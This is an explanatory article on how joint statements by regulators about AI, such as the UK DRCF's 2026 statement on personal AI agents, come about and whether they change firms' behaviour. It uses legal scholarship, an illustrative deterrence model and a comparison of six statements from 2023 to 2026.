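# Joint statements by regulators on AI: how they come about and whether they change behaviour

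## What a joint statement by regulators is

On 30 October 2026 four UK regulators published a joint statement about personal AI agents, AI systems that act for a consumer, for example by buying, booking or moving money. The four were the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces competition and consumer law; the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which sets standards for financial firms; the Information Commission (still abbreviated to ICO, from its older name), which enforces data protection law; and Ofcom, the communications regulator. They work together through a voluntary body, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The DRCF statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), describes the regulators' current work on such agents, how they will continue to cooperate, and how existing law applies. Less than four weeks later Meta launched such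 an agent, Muse, in the UK.

A joint statement is a text that two or more regulators, called its signatories, publish in their own names. It is meant to guide conduct but creates no new legal duties, so lawyers class it as soft law. Each signatory has a remit, which is the set of firms and conduct over which it has legal powers.

The October statement creates no new legal duty, so a firm that ignores it breaks no rule by doing so. But the firm's conduct may still break consumer or data protection law that Parliament passed years ago, which the signatories can enforce with or without a statement. Lawyers read the American equivalents the same way. O'Keefe and Morris, in *EEOC, FTC, and Other Federal Agencies Release Joint Statement on Confronting Bias*, told employers that a 2023 statement by four US agencies changed no law but gave "a glimpse into priority enforcement areas".

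### What it is easily confused with

A regulator that wants to punish a firm after a joint statement has to find a breach of some other provision, usually an older one, because the statement itself isn't binding. A joint rule does bind the firms it covers. For example, five US financial agencies adopted the Volcker rule together in 2013, and a bank that trades for its own profit in ways the rule forbids is breaking the law.

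Joint statements by regulators usually address a whole market, and no firm in that market has to reply. A joint investigation, by contrast, has a named target. In 2020 the UK and Australian data protection authorities opened one into Clearview AI, a company that sells facial recognition searches of photographs gathered from the web.

Guidance from one regulator has the same legal status as a joint statement but only one author. In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026), for example, the CMA told businesses that they are responsible if an agent they use does something illegal, and it needed nobody else's agreement to the wording. Several regulators can also publish separate texts at the same time, each still with a single author. The ICO, the CMA and the FCA did this on the day Muse launched, which Faisal (2026), in *UK Regulators Put Meta's Muse on Notice on Launch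 Day*, called "a rare joint show of force". The same week, the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a page of expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms.

Governments also issue joint declarations on AI, such as the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, which 28 countries and the EU signed in November 2023. Governments can propose new laws, but ministers do not usually open cases against companies. Regulators who sign a joint statement cannot change statutes, but they already have the power to investigate.

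A few texts are borderline cases. The four UK regulators' joint letter of 16 November 2026 counts as a joint statement even though it was addressed to ministers, because the DRCF (2026) described it as also setting out what the regulators expect of firms bringing personal AI agents to market. The DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a foresight paper from March, does not count, because it warns readers not to take it as "an indication of current or future policy" of any member. Even so, Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) told clients that the paper's warnings "still carry some weight".

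### Why one AI product has several regulators

Legislatures gave regulators responsibility for particular areas, such as privacy, lending, broadcasting and fair trading. An AI product can cross several of these areas in a single task. For example, a customer might ask Trolley, an invented shopping agent, to replace a broken washing machine for under £400.

Trolley starts by reading the customer's email, past orders and bank transactions. These are personal data, so the ICO has an interest in what Trolley collects and what it tells the customer about it. If Trolley then decides on its own whether the customer gets credit, a stricter part of data protection law may apply, which requires meaningful human involvement in decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.

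Trolley next searches the websites of forty sellers. Under the UK's Online Safety Act, a service that searches more than one website or database can count as a search engine. If Trolley counts as one, Ofcom would expect its maker to assess and reduce the risk that users come across illegal content, such as a fraudulent shop. Whether the Act covers a given agent depends on the facts, according to the DRCF's foresight paper.

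Trolley ranks the machines, and the seller at the top of the list pays it a commission. If the customer does not know about the commission, the CMA may consider this a breach of consumer law. The CMA would also have a competition case if Trolley and rival agents were colluding on prices. Finally, Trolley suggests paying by store credit and adding an insurance policy, which involves the FCA. Trolley's maker may need FCA authorisation to do this, and may fall under the Consumer Duty, the FCA's requirement that financial firms deliver good outcomes for their retail customers and avoid foreseeable harm.

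Regulators have worked through similar cases. The DRCF showed how one system could fall within all four regulators' remits, using the example of a large retailer's customer assistant that recommends products, arranges refunds and applies loyalty discounts. The CMA's example, as the law firm Ashurst summarises it, is a personal shopping and finance agent that switches providers and buys things for its user. The risks the CMA named included hidden incentives and mistaken switching decisions.

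A single design choice can concern several regulators. Suppose Trolley infers from bank records that a customer worries about money, then offers that customer insurance without disclosing that the insurer pays it. The ICO would look at the inference, the FCA at whether the policy is suitable, and the CMA at the undisclosed payment. The regulators' demands can also conflict. The FCA may want Trolley's maker to keep records so it can monitor how customers fare, while data protection law requires the maker to use only the data it needs. A company that hears from each regulator separately has to decide alone how to balance these demands, which is one reason for regulators to issue joint statements.

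### Who signs

The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) was formed in 2020 and has no legal powers of its own. Its four members each remain accountable for their own decisions, so any enforcement after a DRCF statement comes from one of them.

In the United States the main signatories are federal agencies with powers over consumer protection, credit and discrimination. The heads of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) signed the *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems* (Chopra, Clarke and colleagues) in April 2023. *US Federal Agencies Release a Joint Statement on Automated Systems* (Anand, 2024) lists nine signatories to an expanded version released a year later. The five new ones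 were the departments of Education, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Housing and Urban Development, and Labor.

In the EU, national data protection authorities sit on the European Data Protection Board. The Board often writes jointly with the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, and sometimes with the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law and part of the AI Act.

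The Global Privacy Assembly is a worldwide association of data protection authorities, the public bodies that enforce privacy and personal data law. Sixty-one of these authorities signed a joint statement on AI-generated images.

Financial supervisors have a closer relationship with the firms they oversee than most other regulators, which investigate after they suspect a breach. In the US, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation inspect banks continually. They also issue joint supervisory guidance, a non-binding text describing what examiners expect of banks. This guidance fits the definition of a joint statement, and it may well have more force than most because examiners return to the same banks repeatedly.

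### How to tell whether a statement had an effect

People who ask whether a joint statement "worked" can mean quite different things. The possible effects fall into five steps, running from the regulators' own offices to the product in the customer's hands:

1. The signatories change their own priorities. They move staff or money to the subject, or write it into an annual plan.
2. They contact firms, through meetings, letters and questions that stop short of a formal case. Much of this is private, and outsiders learn of it only when someone chooses to mention it.
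3. They open investigations into named parties.
4. They impose sanctions, such as a fine or an order to stop a practice.
5. Firms change products or practices. Trolley's maker might add a request for approval before each payment, or drop an unfair term from the contract.

Investigations and sanctions are enforcement actions, meaning formal steps against a named party. They leave the best public record, which makes them tempting to count, but the consumer's position depends on whether firms change their behaviour. Firms can do that without any enforcement action, and a company can pay a fine and carry on much as before.

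On the day Muse launched, the CMA (2026) reported that it had spent several weeks discussing UK consumer law with Meta, and that Meta had then changed its terms and conditions to make them fairer. Meta made this change without an investigation or sanction. The change was to the contract, though, and the CMA was still reviewing how Muse behaves in use and kept open the option of acting. Not every company talks to regulators so readily. *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) quotes a complaint from the regulators' November letter that engagement "has not been consistently early or open".

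Even a real change in a product may be unrelated to a statement that came out around the same time. Three checks help determine whether the statement contributed to the change.

One question is whether the change came after the statement. On 8 October 2026 the ICO announced that ten of the largest developers of foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which many AI products run, had made data protection changes or committed to make them. It had also put questions to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about recent tests of AI agents. Neely (2026), a Sydney governance adviser who relayed the announcement in *AI agents*, added that these were enquiries and commitments and that nobody had been found in breach. The DRCF members' joint statement came three weeks later, so it could have prompted the developers' promises only if the companies had known it was coming. Even some of the changes that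 followed the statement would probably have happened anyway, because the regulators used it partly to describe work already under way.

It also matters whether firms that the statement did not address changed. Suppose that 20% of shopping agents on sale in the UK ask the customer before paying, and that a year after a UK statement 50% do. Over the same year, the share among agents on sale only in other countries, where regulators said nothing, rises from 25% to 45%. The UK share rose by 30 percentage points and the other by 20, which leaves 10 points that the statement might explain. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that both shares would have changed by the same amount without the statement, which is often doubtful for AI. Large developers tend to sell much the same product everywhere, so a change made to satisfy UK regulators may also appear abroad, in which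 case the comparison understates the effect. If a statement addresses a whole market, there are also few firms to compare with.

The remaining check is whether something else explains the change, such as a new law, a scandal, a competitor's better product, or pressure from one regulator acting alone. Other causes are hard to rule out for Meta's new terms. The October statement preceded the launch, but the CMA did not say exactly when its talks with Meta began, so it is unclear whether the talks or the statement came first. There is also no published comparison with the terms of similar agents elsewhere. Meta was dealing directly with the CMA, which can fine companies up to 10% of annual global turnover, as Lewis Silkin pointed out in April. That direct contact is the likelier cause, and the joint statement played at most a minor part.

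## Why regulators would sign together, and why firms might listen

The average US law gives powers to almost three executive agencies, according to research cited in *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip*, an article on how American agencies make policy together. Many of these laws do not require the agencies to cooperate, and the agencies themselves initiate most of their joint policymaking. A joint statement takes staff time that each regulator could have spent on its own cases, so regulators need a reason to sign one.

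Much of the theory comes from two American law professors, Freeman and Rossi, whose *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012) argued that shared powers are a lasting feature of government and that regulators have to manage them. Committees in Congress each want a share of a new programme for the agency they oversee. Lawmakers who disagree may split a task between two agencies as a compromise. Often nobody planned the overlap, which built up over decades of separate laws. Merging the agencies is rarely realistic, since both the agencies and their committees resist losing power.

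Regulators share powers in several ways, which affects what coordination can achieve. The Justice Department and the FTC do much the same job when they enforce antitrust law. Food safety is divided by product, with the Food and Drug Administration covering most foods and the Department of Agriculture covering meat and poultry. More than a dozen other agencies are also involved. On federal land along the US border, park managers and border guards have different missions but have to work in the same place. A power line across federal land may need the consent of several agencies, any of which can block it.

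Trolley, the invented shopping agent, is closest to the food safety case. Each UK regulator covers a different part of what Trolley does, and none needs another's permission to act. A regulator that dislikes a draft joint statement can therefore decline to sign and act alone.

### What a regulator gains by signing

The most practical reason for regulators to sign together is to avoid contradicting each other. In 2010 the Justice Department and the FTC published joint guidelines on how they would judge mergers between competitors. Freeman and Rossi thought the guidelines very likely saved the agencies and the companies money, compared with settling the same questions through inconsistent court cases, though they did not measure the saving. A common position also makes it harder for firms to play one regulator off against another. During the 2008 financial crisis, large banks appealed to the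 Treasury and the Federal Reserve, which appears to have undermined the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's efforts to rework mortgages and deal with failing banks.

Regulators may also sign because some activities fall outside all of their remits. Before 2010 the US had five federal financial regulators, yet some financial companies that were not banks escaped regulation. Regulators who compare remits are more likely to notice a gap like this. They can describe it in a joint statement, but closing it usually takes new legislation.

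Regulators can learn from each other by working together. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the US road safety agency wrote joint standards for car emissions and fuel economy, they pooled data and set up joint technical teams. The road safety agency then revised parts of its cost model using the EPA's research. But these were binding standards that the president had asked for, and they took months of shared technical work. Regulators probably learn much less from drafting a few pages of common principles.

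Some motives for signing have more to do with legislators than with firms. Regulators who jointly declare that existing law already covers AI are also arguing against a new statute, which might put a new regulator in charge of the subject. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lends this position some support by challenging the common view that rapid technological change calls for equally rapid lawmaking. Regulators who want more powers can use a joint statement to argue for new legislation, by listing what they cannot reach under existing law. Either kind of statement could achieve what its signatories wanted without any company changing its product.

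A joint statement is also harder to challenge in court than a rule, because it imposes no duty and so gives companies much less to sue over. In the US, companies now have "unprecedented power to delay, derail, or eliminate agency rules", according to *Statutory Hammers* (2026).

Signing can also be a political signal, showing ministers and the public that regulators are paying attention after a scandal or a product launch. A regulator that is the first to warn about a popular new product may look hostile to innovation, and if the warning proves mistaken, it takes the criticism alone. A joint statement spreads these risks, since no regulator has to go first. Both motives are hard to document because regulators seldom admit to them.

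Regulators in different countries have an extra reason to sign together, because the company that worries them is often based abroad. The international lawyer Anne-Marie Slaughter described in *A New World Order* (2004) how national regulators deal directly with their foreign counterparts to exchange information, help with each other's cases and bring their rules closer together. Kal Raustiala argued in *The Architecture of International Cooperation* (2002) that such networks tend to spread the rules of powerful jurisdictions, since a standard becomes more useful to a small regulator as more countries adopt it. This would help explain why so many data protection authorities sign common texts. A large company can easily ignore a warning from one small country, but it may take more notice if sixty other authorities have signed it too.

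### What signing costs

A regulator that signs a joint statement gives up some freedom. If it later brings a case against conduct that the statement seemed to allow, the company will quote the statement in its defence. The regulator's lawyers therefore have reason to prefer wording that commits it to little.

A joint statement with more signatories may carry more weight but contain less, because any regulator can refuse to sign and the text can include only what all of them accept. If three of the four UK regulators wanted to tell firms that a shopping agent must ask the customer before each payment, and the fourth preferred to leave this to the firms, the statement would probably only encourage firms to "consider" asking.

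Agencies also protect their budgets and responsibilities, and a joint text can look like an admission that another agency has a claim on the subject. Even agreements that agencies do sign may have little effect. In 2005 Congress told the Department of Energy to coordinate federal permits for power lines, and nine agencies signed an agreement the following year. Applicants still had to go from one agency to the next, and in 2009 the agencies signed a new agreement with clear deadlines. Freeman and Rossi also warned that such agreements may not survive a change of administration, and that a disgruntled agency can block one by refusing to cooperate.

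Shared responsibility can also blur accountability. Shah (2018) argues in *Congress's Agency Coordination* that when US statutes require agencies to coordinate, it may become less clear how they answer to the president. Voluntary statements have a similar weakness, because if four regulators sign one and nothing happens, each can say that the others were better placed to act.

### Should regulators warn or make rules?

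A joint statement is a kind of informal warning, and legal scholars disagree about whether regulators should rely on warnings at all. Wu (2011), in *Agency Threats*, defended them for fast-changing industries, where regulators have poor information. A rule would write that poor information into law for years, and lawsuits would leave everyone uncertain in the meantime. If regulators did nothing, the public would have no influence while the industry took shape. Wu argued that warnings avoid both problems because regulators can issue them quickly and change them easily. Wu thought they were much harder to justify in settled industries, where the facts are clearer.

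Under Wu's definition, a threat must give at least some warning that the regulator may act against something firms are doing or planning, which excludes policy guidelines and reports. A joint statement would count if it promised to use existing powers against a particular practice, but not if it only described the signatories' work programmes. Wu's best-known example is a 2004 speech in which Michael Powell, then chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), told internet providers to respect four "Internet Freedoms", including the freedom to use the applications of one's choice. A year later the FCC investigated Madison River, a small telephone company accused of blocking internet calls, and the company paid $15,000 to end the case.

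*Regulating Disruptive Innovation* (Cortez, 2014) criticises regulators for issuing warnings as a temporary measure and then leaving them in place. Its main example is the FDA, which issued flexible warnings about medical software in the 1980s. These went stale as computing changed radically, because regulators tend not to return to a subject until a disaster forces them to. Cortez's later paper, *Digital Health and Regulatory Experimentation at the FDA*, described the agency as finally starting to experiment with frameworks designed for software, including AI. Cortez advised treating warnings as a short step towards binding action, as the FCC had done with internet policy. Regulators who fear acting too early could experiment with the timing of rules or with other methods of enforcement.

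Even the FCC, the more successful example, did not adopt binding rules until 2010, six years after Powell's speech. In between, it ruled against the cable company Comcast, but a federal court threw the ruling out because the FCC had no jurisdiction. Wu and Cortez agree that warnings can be useful at first, and much of their disagreement is about whether regulators will later replace them. Two agencies are too few to tell how often that happens, but a joint statement is harder to update because every signatory has to agree again.

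Brito (2014), in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*, thought Wu was wrong to suggest that regulators must either make a rule or ignore the industry. A regulator with poor information can investigate, hold workshops or publish a formal request for evidence. It can also start making a rule and stop if the rule turns out to be unnecessary, and US law allows faster procedures in urgent cases. This is a good reply to Wu's claim, but it is weaker on speed, because an inquiry puts no limits on what firms do while it is running.

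Brito's other objection was that warnings avoid public comment and court review. Before a US agency adopts a binding rule, it normally has to publish a draft and consider comments, and companies can then challenge the rule in court. Joint guidance can skip the comment process, and a company may be able to challenge it only after an agency brings a case. Madison River paid without admitting wrongdoing, or even that the FCC had authority over the matter. Courts later found repeatedly that the FCC lacked the power to make that kind of internet rule.

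If firms comply with a regulator's warning, a court may never rule on whether it was lawful. Anna Gomez, a commissioner at the FCC, has said that none of the agency's many investigations of perceived government critics led to an enforcement action, and that their aim was to pressure broadcasters into giving in beforehand. This is one commissioner's view of her colleagues in a bitter political dispute.

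Joint statements have the advantage of being public, unlike many warnings. Álvarez Ugarte (2026), in *Ruling by bullying*, examined 92 events from 2021 that a US court had listed in a case about government pressure on social media companies. Of these, 67 were emails, meetings and calls that outsiders could not have seen at the time. The Supreme Court later found the evidence in that case insufficient, and critics say the lower court misrepresented some of the exchanges. The count is therefore only a rough guide, but it suggests that a published statement may be accompanied by a good deal of private contact. Critics can at least read and answer the published part. Álvarez Ugarte also found that the legal objection to such pressure is mostly American, since courts in Europe and Latin America have not treated it as a problem.

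### When a firm would comply

Many studies have found that firms respond to informal pressure. Álvarez Ugarte lists examples from electricity prices, hedge funds and the use of chemicals in Swedish textiles. Many of these cases involve threats to introduce new rules, but a joint statement about AI usually warns that regulators will enforce existing ones. A simple model of deterrence, in which firms obey to avoid penalties, is useful here.

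Let *p* be the chance that regulators catch and sanction a firm for breaking the law, *F* the penalty, and *c* the cost of complying. A firm that cares only about money complies if

*p* × *F* > *c*

Suppose Trolley's maker is hiding the commissions it earns from sellers. The numbers here are invented. Disclosing the commissions would cost the company £1.5 million a year in lost income, engineering and legal advice. The penalty for hiding them would be £20 million, and the company puts the chance of a sanction this year at 5%. Its expected penalty is 5% of £20 million, or £1 million, so it keeps the commissions hidden. It would disclose them if it thought the chance was above 7.5%, because the expected penalty would then exceed £1.5 million.

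A joint statement cannot change *F*, because legislation sets the maximum penalty, but it can change the company's estimate of *p*. Suppose the company is unsure whether the regulators are serious. It puts the chance of a sanction at 12% if they are and 3% if they are not, so its overall estimate of 5% implies that it thinks there is about a 22% chance they are serious. The regulators then publish a joint statement naming hidden commissions as a priority, and the company raises that chance to two in three. Its estimate of *p* rises to 9% and its expected penalty to £1.8 million, which is more than the cost of disclosure, so it discloses.

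But the company will keep watching how regulators treat other firms. Suppose ten similar firms go on hiding their commissions and none is sanctioned for a year. The chance of that is about 28% if the regulators were serious and about 74% if they were not, so the company should lower its probability that they were serious from two in three to about 43%. Its estimate of *p* then falls to 6.9% and its expected penalty to just under £1.4 million. If the company can easily reverse the change, hiding the commissions again becomes more profitable than disclosing them.

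The statement can also lower *c*. Say that £0.6 million of the £1.5 million goes on working out what the ICO, the CMA and the FCA each expect, and on building separate disclosures to satisfy them. If the three regulators agree on one form of disclosure, the cost of complying falls to £0.9 million. That is below the original expected penalty of £1 million, so the company would comply even if it still put the chance of a sanction at 5%. The saving depends on the regulators being specific, because a list of shared principles would save the company very little work.

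Having two regulators seems to make a sanction more likely. If the chance of a sanction is *p*₁ from one and *p*₂ from the other, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

If two regulators each have a 5% chance of acting, independently of each other, the chance that at least one acts is 9.75%. At a penalty of £20 million from whichever regulator acts, the expected penalty is £1.95 million, which is enough to make Trolley's maker disclose.

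This sum has two problems. First, both regulators had their powers before they signed anything, so the statement adds to deterrence only if the company had been overlooking one of them or if signing makes them more active. Second, the formula assumes that each regulator acts independently. In practice, each may see the other's name on the statement and leave the work to the other. Freeman and Rossi noted that shared responsibility can tempt agencies to shirk, and cited research arguing that giving several agencies the same task most often leads to neglect. If each regulator's chance of acting falls from 5% to 2%, the combined chance is 3.96%, lower than the 5% from a single regulator that knows the job is its own. The two regulators deter more than that single one only if each keeps its chance above about 2.5%. Freeman and Rossi thought that coordination could help, because agencies that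 work closely together can see when one of them is not doing its part. Coordination seems more likely to help if the signatories agree who will take which cases.

The model leaves out a good deal, including that bad publicity can cost a company more than a fine and that some companies obey the law without calculating anything. For companies that do, a joint statement may work simply by explaining what the law requires.

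### Four predictions

If this account is roughly right, the evidence on joint statements should show four things.

1. Closely supervised firms respond most. Examiners can ask a bank what it did about the text, so the bank's estimate of *p* should rise sharply. The same statement should therefore change banks more than it changes app developers, which have no examiners.

2. Vague texts do little until the signatories clarify them. A firm cannot tell whether a general principle applies to its own product, so neither *p* nor *c* changes much. Firms should start to move when regulators publish detailed answers or bring a first case, which may be long after the statement came out.

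3. Effects fade when the signatories' priorities change. New leadership, a budget cut or a few quiet years should all lower firms' estimates of *p*. Changes that firms made because a common standard was cheaper should last longer, since going back would save them little.

4. Activity moves to firms outside the signatories' remits. When a supervised firm drops a profitable practice, its customers may go to a competitor that the signatories cannot reach, such as a lender that is not a bank or a developer based abroad. The practice then declines by less than the behaviour of the supervised firms suggests, and a study that covered only those firms would overstate what the statement achieved.

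## What the statements on AI say

If vague texts do little to change firms' behaviour, as the deterrence model predicts, the wording of a joint statement matters. Six joint statements from 2023 to 2026, ranging from a list of technical measures to a few paragraphs of principles, give a fair idea of what regulators have been willing to endorse.

Two of the statements come from the United States. Chopra and colleagues issued one on automated systems for four agencies in April 2023. A year later nine agencies signed an expanded version, the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024). In July 2024, Vestager, Cardell and colleagues issued the *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products* (2024) on behalf of the competition enforcers of the EU (the European Commission), the UK (the CMA)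 and the US (the Justice Department and the FTC).

Data protection authorities wrote two more. Twelve of them signed the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint statement on data scraping and the protection of privacy* (2023), which is about the automated copying of personal data from websites. AI is not its main subject, but the authorities listed facial recognition databases as one use of the copied data. Sixty-one authorities signed the other, *Joint Statement on AI-Generated Imagery and the Protection of Privacy* (2026), which is cited here from the copy by JOIC, Jersey's data protection authority. The newest of the six is the DRCF members' October 2026 statement on personal AI agents.

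| Statement | Signatories | Addressed to | Stated trigger | New duty | Named firm or deadline | Promised follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chopra and colleagues, April 2023, on automated systems | 4 US federal agencies | Developers and users of automated systems | Growing everyday use of these systems | None | None | Monitoring, and a pledge to use existing powers "vigorously" |
| Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and others, August 2023, on data scraping | 12 data protection authorities | Social media companies, other websites and their users | More reports of mass scraping | None | Six companies; replies invited within one month | Signatories share the replies and may publish them |
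| Justice Department and others, April 2024, on automated systems | 9 US federal agencies | Developers and users of automated systems | Growing everyday use of these systems | None | None | A CFPB rule on data brokers, still under consideration |
| Vestager and colleagues, July 2024, on competition in AI | 4 competition authorities in the EU, UK and US | Firms that develop or supply AI, especially large ones | Rapid development of generative AI | None | None | Vigilance, and use of powers "where appropriate" |
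| JOIC and others, February 2026, on AI-generated images | 61 data protection authorities | All organisations that develop or use image and video generators | Image generators built into social media | None | None | An aim to share information about their approaches |
| DRCF members, October 2026, on personal AI agents | 4 UK regulators | Firms that offer personal AI agents | Growing availability and use of agents | None | None in the DRCF's summary | Continued collaboration |

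### Reminders, expectations and commitments

In statements like these, a reminder restates a legal duty that firms already have. An expectation describes conduct that the regulators want from firms, ideally in enough detail for a firm to check its own product against it. A commitment is a signatory's promise about its own actions, and it is measurable if an outsider could tell by some date whether the signatory had kept it.

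Suppose the UK regulators were writing about Trolley, the invented shopping agent. "Consumer law applies to shopping agents" would be a reminder. "A shopping agent should show any commission next to the price" would be an expectation. "We will test ten shopping agents by June and publish the results" would be a measurable commitment.

The statements contain reminders of existing law, expectations and commitments, though measurable commitments are rare. The 61 authorities that signed the imagery statement "remind all organisations" that image generators must comply with existing laws, including privacy rules. The twelve authorities that wrote about scraping expect websites to consider measures such as "rate limiting", which means capping how many profiles one account can visit in an hour or a day. The four US agencies pledged to "vigorously use our collective authorities", but nobody could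 show that they had broken this pledge, because they attached no date, number or specific practice to it.

In the deterrence model, a detailed expectation mainly lowers the cost of complying, while a reminder is most useful to a company that had not realised the law applied to its product. A measurable commitment should do most to raise a company's estimate of its chance of being sanctioned, because regulators would be embarrassed to miss a deadline they had set in public.

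The same recommendation can restate the law in one country and express an expectation in another. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its co-signatories used the word "should" throughout, but they said that many of their recommendations were "explicit statutory requirements in particular jurisdictions". For example, they asked websites to tell users and regulators about scraping wherever it may count as a data breach. Websites there may already have that duty, while websites elsewhere would be following a recommendation. A company that operates worldwide therefore can't treat the whole list as optional and has to work out country by country which items are law.

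### How closely the texts follow one pattern

A sceptic would be partly right to expect that in every joint statement on AI, regulators say existing law applies, list what they have already done, promise to be vigilant, and commit to nothing measurable.

Five of the six texts say explicitly that existing law applies. The US agencies wrote "Existing legal authorities apply" in 2023 and kept the sentence in 2024. The scraping authorities warned that personal data on a public web page is still subject to privacy law in most countries. The DRCF members set out how existing legal frameworks apply to agents. Only the competition enforcers left the point implicit, probably because few people doubted that competition law covers AI companies. They were more worried about acting too late, and promised to use their powers before the risks became "entrenched or irreversible harms".

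Lists of the regulators' own past work are less common. Both US statements and the DRCF statement have them. The competition enforcers wrote only that they had recognised AI's potential "in a variety of documents and fora". Neither group of data protection authorities listed its own cases. The scraping authorities instead wrote that some social media companies had controls in place, and that the authorities' expectations built on what those companies were doing. This makes the statement's effect harder to detect, because a website that limited visits to profiles in 2024 may have been doing so before the authorities asked.

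Promises of vigilance come mainly from American agencies and competition authorities. Vestager and colleagues used the words "vigilant" or "vigilance" at least four times, and the US agencies reiterated their "resolve to monitor" automated systems. Data protection authorities were more inclined to ask companies to come to them. The signatories of the imagery statement called on organisations to "engage proactively with regulators". Similarly, the UK regulators told firms to talk to them "early and openly" in the letter that followed their October statement, which Loosemore quotes. A firm can check whether it has done this, although "early" is open to interpretation.

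Sceptics are almost entirely right that the statements contain no measurable commitments. The closest is in the scraping statement, which the authorities sent directly to Alphabet, ByteDance, Meta, Microsoft, Sina and X. They invited the companies to explain within a month how they were complying, and undertook to share any replies among themselves. But the companies were free not to reply, outsiders could not see whether the authorities shared the replies, and the authorities said only that they "may" publish them. Still, the statement gave journalists and campaigners six named companies and a deadline to ask about, which none of the other five texts does in the same way.

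The strongest language in the competition statement has no particular target. The enforcers wrote that they would closely scrutinise any claim that making AI products work together requires sacrifices in privacy or security. This is useful notice to a dominant company that plans to cite privacy as a reason for shutting out rivals, though the enforcers did not commit to opening a case. Mintz's *Top Competition Enforcers in the US, EU, and UK Release Joint Statement* (2024), a law firm's note to clients, described the text as "silent on specific enforcement actions". The firm still thought its publication suggested more scrutiny to come.

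### The American statement a year later

The US agencies published much the same text in 2023 and 2024. Most of the opening is identical, including the explanation that bias can come from unrepresentative data, opaque models or designers' mistaken assumptions about users. The 2024 title is broader, covering civil rights, fair competition, consumer protection and equal opportunity, where the 2023 title covered discrimination and bias.

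The lists of past work grew most. In 2023 the CFPB cited a circular telling lenders that a complex or opaque model is no defence for breaking the law. In 2024 it added a second circular, which said lenders must give accurate and specific reasons when they turn someone down. It had also joined five other agencies in proposing a rule on the models used to value homes. The EEOC had published a second technical document, on disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice, such as an automated CV filter, disadvantages a protected group more than others. The FTC reported that it had banned a company from using facial recognition for surveillance.

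An employer or lender would learn something from the new items on the list, but the list is weak evidence that the 2023 statement caused any of them. The Justice Department's new entries include a meeting of civil rights officials that President Biden's executive order on AI had called for. None of the new items is a case that the four original signatories brought jointly.

The texts show what several regulators agreed to publish, but not whether they acted. Even where regulators describe their own actions, each agency chose what to include, and nobody knows which items would have happened anyway. A text with no promises does not prove inaction, because regulators may be talking to companies privately, as the CMA was with Meta, or preparing cases they cannot yet mention.

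### Does a longer list of names mean a vaguer text?

The theory of joint action predicts that statements with more signatories will be less specific. The two statements by data protection authorities fit this well. The scraping statement, which has twelve signatories, recommends that websites appoint staff to deal with scraping, watch for new accounts that look up other users unusually fast, use tests that distinguish people from bots, block suspicious addresses and send legal letters to scrapers. It also recommends stress-testing these controls and collecting figures on incidents.

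The imagery statement is about 400 words long, excluding the names of its 61 signatories, and sets out four principles. Developers should have "robust safeguards" against non-consensual intimate images, "meaningful transparency" about what their systems can do, an effective way for people to request removal of harmful content, and extra protection for children. A developer could check whether it has a removal form but would find it harder to judge whether its safeguards are robust. The authorities asked for a rapid response to removal requests but set no deadline. Unlike the authorities that signed the scraping statement, they named no company, although they mentioned image generators built into widely used social media platforms.

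Nine of the twelve authorities that signed the scraping statement also signed the shorter imagery statement, so the imagery group included authorities with experience of writing a detailed text. The larger group may have had to settle for less detail, and it may also have been in more of a hurry, since the signatories wrote that the harms called for "urgent regulatory attention".

Only four authorities signed the competition statement, yet it is as general as the imagery statement, so the number of signatories is not a reliable guide to how specific a statement will be. Its principles are fair dealing, interoperability (AI products and their inputs working with one another) and choice. The subject probably explains much of this generality. Scraping is a familiar practice with well-known countermeasures, whereas the competition enforcers were writing about markets whose future, they said,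 had "many unknowns".

The 61 signatories also represent fewer than 61 countries. Five are Canadian (the federal commissioner and four provincial ones), and the European Data Protection Board signed alongside several of its national members. Spain's Basque and Catalan authorities signed, but its national authority did not. No US federal agency signed.

### What the qualifiers are for

Regulators have good reasons to include phrases like "guided by our respective laws" and "where appropriate", even though they can look like padding. The simplest is that a regulator can only use the powers that its own legislature gave it. For example, the competition enforcers wrote that the CMA, the Justice Department and the FTC would watch for threats to consumers. They left out the European Commission because only the other three signed as authorities with consumer protection powers, not because the enforcers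 disagreed.

The signatories of the imagery statement aim to share information only "to the extent that such sharing is consistent with applicable laws". Regulators often collect evidence from companies under a duty of confidence, and a general promise to share it with sixty other authorities could put them in breach of that duty.

A regulator also has to judge each case on its facts. If four regulators announced that they would punish a certain kind of partnership between AI companies, a company could argue that they had made up their minds before hearing from it. This may partly explain why the competition enforcers wrote that partnerships "in some cases" may do no harm, and that their decisions would remain "sovereign and independent".

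The US agencies that issued the 2023 statement had a further reason to be careful, because companies can usually challenge a "final agency action" in court. The agencies ended with a note that the statement was not such an action, created no rights or obligations, and gave no technical assistance on how to comply. They were therefore presenting it as a reminder, and a company looking for instructions had to go to the separate circulars and guides they listed.

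The UK regulators' independence is deliberate. In 2021 a House of Lords committee recommended giving the DRCF a legal basis and the power to resolve conflicts between its members. According to *DRCF* (Rijo, 2026), the government refused, arguing that this might make it unclear who was independent and accountable for what. Each member can therefore still speak for itself. On the day Muse launched, for example, the CMA limited its comments to consumer protection, while noting that data protection and financial regulation would matter too.

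These qualifiers leave a signatory free to act first, act alone or not act. Two competition authorities could review the same investment in an AI developer, and one could block it while the other approved it, without either contradicting the statement they signed in July 2024. A new agency head could drop the subject without having to withdraw anything.

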